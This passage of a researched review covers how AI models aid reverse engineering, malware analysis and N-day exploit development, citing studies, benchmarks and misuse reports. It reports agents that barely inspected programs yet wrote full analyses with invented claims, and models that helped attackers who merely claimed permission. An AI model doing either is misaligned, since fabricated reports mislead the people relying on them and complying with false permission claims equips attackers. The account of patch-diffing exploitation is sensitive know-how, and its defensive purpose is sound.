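The understanding rate divides score by time, so it depends on speed as much as depth. Someone who scores 3 and stops after 30 minutes has a rate of 0.10, while someone who solves the whole program in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.08. Participants decided when to stop. The published averages for score and time combine sessions with and without the model, so they don't show whether novices understood more with the model or just finished sooner. Across both conditions, novices averaged 3.8 out of 8 on RPC and 2.5 on Secrets, well short of a solution. For work that is only useful when complete, a doubled rate could overstate the benefit considerably.

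The scoring may also favour the model. Five of the 14 specific points across the two programs were for naming a known algorithm, which is what the model did best. Part of the novices' gain may therefore come from identifying standard components, in which case the gain would be smaller on a program made up mostly of custom code.

*REx86* (2025) did measure final success in a teaching laboratory, where students had three hours to work out the purpose of a small, specially written malware sample. The success rate was 53% among students with a specialised 7-billion-parameter model, 31% among those with the general model it was built from, and 33% among those with no model. The analysis covered only 43 students, and none of these differences was statistically significant. It also excluded 17 other students who had done poorly on earlier assignments and might have needed the most help.

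Failing to find a difference between novices with the model and experts doesn't prove that they performed equally. With 24 sessions in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The study could easily have missed a moderate gap between the groups or a moderate gain for experts. The paper also tests each group's gain separately. A significant gain for novices and a non-significant one for experts suggests that novices gained more, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the gains.

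### Which way the limits point for current agents

The programs were small and had no obfuscation or protection. GPT-4o explained one function at a time when asked, so it would probably have helped novices less with a large program, where experience in deciding where to look probably matters more. Current agents decide where to look themselves and can save more work on a larger program, so results from small programs may understate their benefit.

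Because the study banned debugging, it may exaggerate both the harm from false leads and the model's benefit. Running the program might have quickly exposed the invented buffer overflows, and people working without a model would normally have had a debugger to help them. The results are a poor guide to how agents that can run a program themselves would perform.

The clearest reason to expect larger effects now is the age of the models. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original one, gave the same two programs to agents working alone in IDA Pro, again without a debugger. The table gives average scores out of the seven specific points.

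| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Ten people with the highest understanding rates | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten people with the lowest rates | 1.7 | 0.7 |

These three agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. To check the claim of parity, Doria and colleagues tested whether the data ruled out an agent being more than one point worse than the best people. All three agents passed this test on both programs, but the other six models they tried did not. The programs' source code was public before some of the models finished training, so familiarity may have helped.

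A model's performance also depends on how it receives the code. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 on RPC as an agent but 6.8 when it got the whole decompiled program at once. The single-function plugin may likewise have limited the older models in the human study.

On programs of this size, then, a novice could now give an agent the entire task and get an analysis about as good as the best participants'. That would be much more help than the 2024–25 experiment measured, but the novice would still have to judge whether to believe the result. Doria and colleagues recorded 17 runs that scored zero. In 12 of them, all from open-weight models, the agent barely looked at the program but still produced a full write-up with invented claims. The best runs were also hard to check, because they left no names or comments in IDA's database for a person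 to inspect.

### Human evidence since the study

A search in early December 2026 found no study that compares people's reverse engineering with and without a 2026 model. Doria and colleagues mention a human study in the evaluation of BINREX, an automated analysis agent, but don't describe its design or report its results. In *BinXSight* (2026), 27 experienced reverse engineers and doctoral students rated a model's summaries of programs. Ratings are weak evidence of performance, because the experts in the earlier experiment rated several features as helpful even though their understanding rate hardly changed.

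Hacking competitions give some idea of how people now work with agents. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants in a live event and found that teams handed larger subtasks to the AI as the event went on. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a member of the team Shellphish describes a 2026 qualifying round in which no one on the team had a decompiler open. Their agents did the reverse engineering while the team suggested approaches, rejected faulty results and fixed the agents' tools.

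If that division of labour is typical, the important skill is shifting from reading code to directing agents and judging their work. Experts might then gain more from agents than they did from GPT-4o's summaries, and the gap between them and novices could widen again. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, which draws on competition data from 2026, reports faster onboarding and broader participation, but also a growing gap between people's ability to use AI systems and their ability to understand and supervise them. But the user's skill may hardly matter on tasks that an agent can finish correctly by itself.

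## Uses in malware analysis, vulnerability research and attack

Microsoft's Defender security software scans more than a billion devices, and an expert has to reverse engineer some of the files it finds to determine whether they are malicious. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype agent that does this work without an analyst.

### Project Ire

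Project Ire starts with a file and no information about its origin. Standard tools identify the file type and map the program's possible execution paths. A language model then analyzes the functions using decompilers and other tools, and adds each finding to a log called the chain of evidence. Before the agent gives its verdict, a validator checks the claims in its report against that log and statements from malware experts. In one malicious sample, the agent mistook a function for anti-debugging code, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported.

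Microsoft tested the agent on two sets of files. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the agent flags.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that no other Microsoft tool could classify | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers are known to use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. The correct answers are therefore fairly reliable, but some of these drivers may have been in the models' training data. The second set avoids that problem because all of its files were newer than the training data. Those files were awaiting manual review by experts, and Microsoft does not explain how it determined the correct answer for each one.

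Recall is the weak point on the harder set, where the prototype caught only about one in four malicious files. Help Net Security's *Project Ire* reported nearly nine in ten, confusing recall with precision. The three rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious. The prototype would then have flagged about 650 files, some 70 of them wrongly, and missed roughly 1,600 malicious ones. Its correct detections still save experts a good deal of time, since every other automated tool had failed on these files.

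The precision would not carry over to ordinary files, few of which are malicious. If the error rates stayed the same and only 1% of files were malicious,

precision = (0.26 × 0.01) ÷ (0.26 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

and about 16 in 17 alarms would be false. The agent suits a queue of files that are already suspicious. It has also produced at least one result that mattered in practice. Before any human analyst at Microsoft, it made a case strong enough to justify automatic blocking of one sample from an advanced hacking group, and Defender now blocks that sample.

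Microsoft has a commercial interest in these results. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, an undated project page, the agent will ship inside the Defender organisation as Binary Analyzer.

Full analysis of every file would also cost too much for a service that handles large volumes. VirusTotal (2025), Google's malware-scanning service, describes a cheaper method for programs compiled for Apple computers. Its system extracts the entry points, important imports and exports, informative text and summaries of selected functions, and sends only these to Google's Gemini model. The system could miss malicious code in a function it leaves out.

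### Rebuilding a backdoor, Slack and Finder

In November 2026, the security company Intezer had agents rebuild source code for whole programs. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes three targets: a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco Talos attributes to the hacking group Turla; Slack, the workplace messaging program; and Finder, the Mac file manager.

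Intezer published the most detailed checks for the backdoor. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, directed the work, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 filled three other roles. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code, which compiled to a file less than 2% larger than the original. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two binaries, matched all but seven of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8% similar.

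Intezer's researchers acknowledge that this is "a statement about shape". To check behaviour, their software compared each rebuilt function with the original in a readable translation of the machine code. That should catch many errors, but running both versions on the same inputs, as Liu and colleagues did, is a stronger check. Zorz reports no result from such a test.

The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for Intezer to add a text-completion feature to it, but this is weaker evidence about decompilation than it sounds. The agents worked from Slack's minified client code, which is source code that a tool has compressed by shortening names and removing spacing. Slack's server is not available to download, so the agents wrote a substitute using the real program's network traffic and the company's documentation. Finder, by contrast, is a compiled program, and its reconstruction still has gaps, including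 the handling of files stored only online and actions that depend on other parts of the operating system.

Intezer did not publish how long the three projects took or what they cost, so it is hard to tell who else could repeat them. The company sells automated security analysis and benefits from showing that agents can do such work. It advises software makers to encrypt or obfuscate their code, but on SRE-Bench such protection was only a moderate obstacle for the best agents.

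### From a security update to an attack

Working source code is also useful for finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had reconstructed source code from closed-source binaries and then searched for vulnerabilities using both the reconstruction and the original binary. The reconstruction is easier to read, while the original can be used to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Using both also guards against missing a vulnerability that the reconstruction accidentally fixed.

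*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how reverse engineering contributes to attacks. An N-day is a flaw that has been disclosed or patched but remains on machines that have not been updated. Attackers can compare the program before and after the update to see where to look for the flaw, a practice called patch diffing. This used to take scarce experts a long time. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

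Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. All of them let someone who already has a limited account take full control of the machine. For each flaw, the model received what an attacker could have on the day of the patch:

- the old and new binaries
- Microsoft's public symbols, which give the names of functions
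- Ghidra's decompilation of the old version
- a function-by-function comparison of the two versions
- Microsoft's short advisory about the flaw

The agent had a command line, a text editor and a test machine running the vulnerable version of Windows, but no internet access. It had three attempts at each flaw. The researchers first tested whether it could trigger the flaw and crash the machine, which shows that it has understood the bug, and then whether it could build a complete exploit that took full control. They checked each result by recompiling the agent's code and running it on a fresh machine, and a separate model looked for cheating and for crashes caused by a different bug.

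They also ran a similar test on 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. In this test, the models could read the change to the source code because Firefox's source is public.

| Model | Windows: crashes, of 21 | Windows: exploits | Firefox: crashes, of 18 | Firefox: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 | – | – |
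| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 | – | 1 |

On Windows, Mythos Preview caused its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The other models were nearly as good at triggering the flaws, but none completed a Windows exploit. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. The models therefore differed most in their ability to exploit a flaw once they could trigger it.

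The lack of source code did not obviously hinder the models. Mythos Preview triggered 86% of the flaws in Windows, which is closed-source, and 78% of those in Firefox, which is open-source. The two sets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of source code, and the Windows binaries were easier to read than most commercial software because Microsoft publishes their function names. Even so, the results offer little evidence that keeping source code private protects a widely used product once a patch is out.

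Defenders install patches slowly by comparison. Xiao and colleagues use the schedule of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update management service, which they consider fairly fast. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. At the speed they measured, they say, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the patch. Microsoft's forecasts were a poor guide to which flaws could safely be left unpatched. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely.

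The experiment does not fully support some of the study's conclusions. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could turn a month of patches into exploits in a single afternoon. But specialists prepared the files and built the test system, the models ran without safeguards, and no novice took part. The eight Firefox exploits alone took roughly 12 hours, counting only the fastest successful attempts. The test machine was also set to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, which gives clearer feedback than an ordinary computer would. A real attacker would still need a first foothold on the victim's machine and a way to avoid detection. The study does establish that a step which used to take experts weeks can now take hours.

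Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers finding flaws without knowing where to look, which is harder than working from an N-day, where a patch points to the flaw. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the most difficult category.

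Astra found a previously unknown flaw in an up-to-date phone by reverse engineering the system components that handle text messages. The flaw let an app with permission only to read messages change or delete them. The model tested the attack on databases of its own before using it on the target message. Irregular is withholding the details while the maker is being told, so outsiders cannot yet check the finding. Irregular describes three discoveries and attributes only this one to reverse engineering. One of the others was in an open-source database, so the model did not need to reverse engineer it.

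### What attackers have been seen doing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the clearest public case of attackers using a model in this way. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, connected Claude to a decompiler and had it examine the firmware of network appliances around the clock. The Claude agents made thousands of decompilation requests, proposed possible flaws, and tested attack code on the group's own copies of the products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab.

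This is observed use, because Anthropic could see the requests. The resulting harm is less clear. The group tried to break into the same kinds of appliance at several government organisations, but Anthropic does not link any successful break-in to a flaw found by decompilation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operation as the work of two Chinese undergraduates, whereas Anthropic identifies two students among several operators. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so the operators were not obviously novices.

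Two other cases in the same report involve reverse engineering, but the model's role is uncertain. A group linked to Russian espionage stole a software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse engineering the system. Anthropic says the group used AI throughout its operations but does not say what Claude did in this step. A criminal operator downloaded and decompiled 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and access keys. Conventional tools can decompile Android apps, and a standard scanner did the searching, so the case is better evidence of automation than of a model understanding compiled code.

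Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how a group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a binary security expert to get help finding flaws in TP-Link router firmware. Google reports the prompts but not whether they produced results. In the report's more prominent case, criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a large scale. Google infers with high confidence that AI helped, because the attack script had features typical of a model's writing, including an invented severity score. The flaw was in an open-source tool, so nobody had to decompile the tool to find it.

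Broader collections of evidence point mostly to uses other than reverse engineering. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over the previous year. About two thirds used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to obfuscate files or information. This suggests that attackers ask models to help make programs harder to analyse more often than to help analyse them. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) studied prompt logs that attackers had left exposed. None of the cases centres on decompiling a binary, although one actor rebuilt a victim's Android game and ran it as a rival product.

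OpenAI disabled accounts that Russian-speaking actors had used to build malware tools, and found no evidence that its models gave them capabilities unavailable from public sources. The case did not involve reverse engineering, so it is not evidence for or against Anthropic's account of GTG-10007.

The public record of attackers using models to reverse engineer software therefore consists of only one well-described campaign, one set of prompts with no known result, and a few ambiguous cases. This isn't evidence that the practice is rare, because AI companies see only the use of their own services and publish the cases they find most notable. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider.

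### Who gets access

Attackers and legitimate researchers make much the same requests, so models that rely on the user's explanation are easy to mislead. In Biasini's logs, attackers mostly just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Biasini said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to serve people who do vulnerability research for a living.

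AI companies have responded by checking who the user is. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, with precautions that included "trusted access for advanced capabilities" (Fortune, 2026). Vetted defenders in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak programmes get fewer refusals for work such as binary analysis, and GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of its general model intended for security work. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models block clearly prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, while defenders who need help with riskier dual-use work go through the program.

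The case for restricting access rests on the gap between the strongest models and the rest. In the Windows study, Opus 4.8 could trigger most of the flaws but exploit none, while Mythos Preview exploited eight. Keeping attackers away from the strongest model for even a few months could therefore make a real difference. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models during the period it covered and partly credits their safeguards. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the models were new and Anthropic had restricted access to some of them.

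Attackers can also get around vetting by stealing an approved customer's access. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A separate group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

The harm to defenders is easier to see. GPT-6 Astra's refusals left much of the public SRE-Bench test without a result, and an analyst dealing with an infected network may have no time to apply for an exemption. Companies with a security department can probably pass the checks easily. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers, who also find and report flaws, may have more trouble.

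Attackers who meet a refusal can also switch to another model. One actor in Biasini's logs spent a long time trying to persuade a model to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. If the same lag applied to exploiting Windows patches, anyone could have had a model as capable at this as April's Mythos Preview by October or November. The lag may be longer for reverse engineering, since the open-weight models tested on SRE-Bench solved almost nothing.

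Restricting access to the models therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they can use it. In six months, a well-run company can move to faster updates, especially if its security staff can use the restricted models. The delay helps much less with the medical devices and industrial control systems that Xiao and colleagues single out, because these may run firmware that only the vendor can change or accept updates only during fixed maintenance windows.
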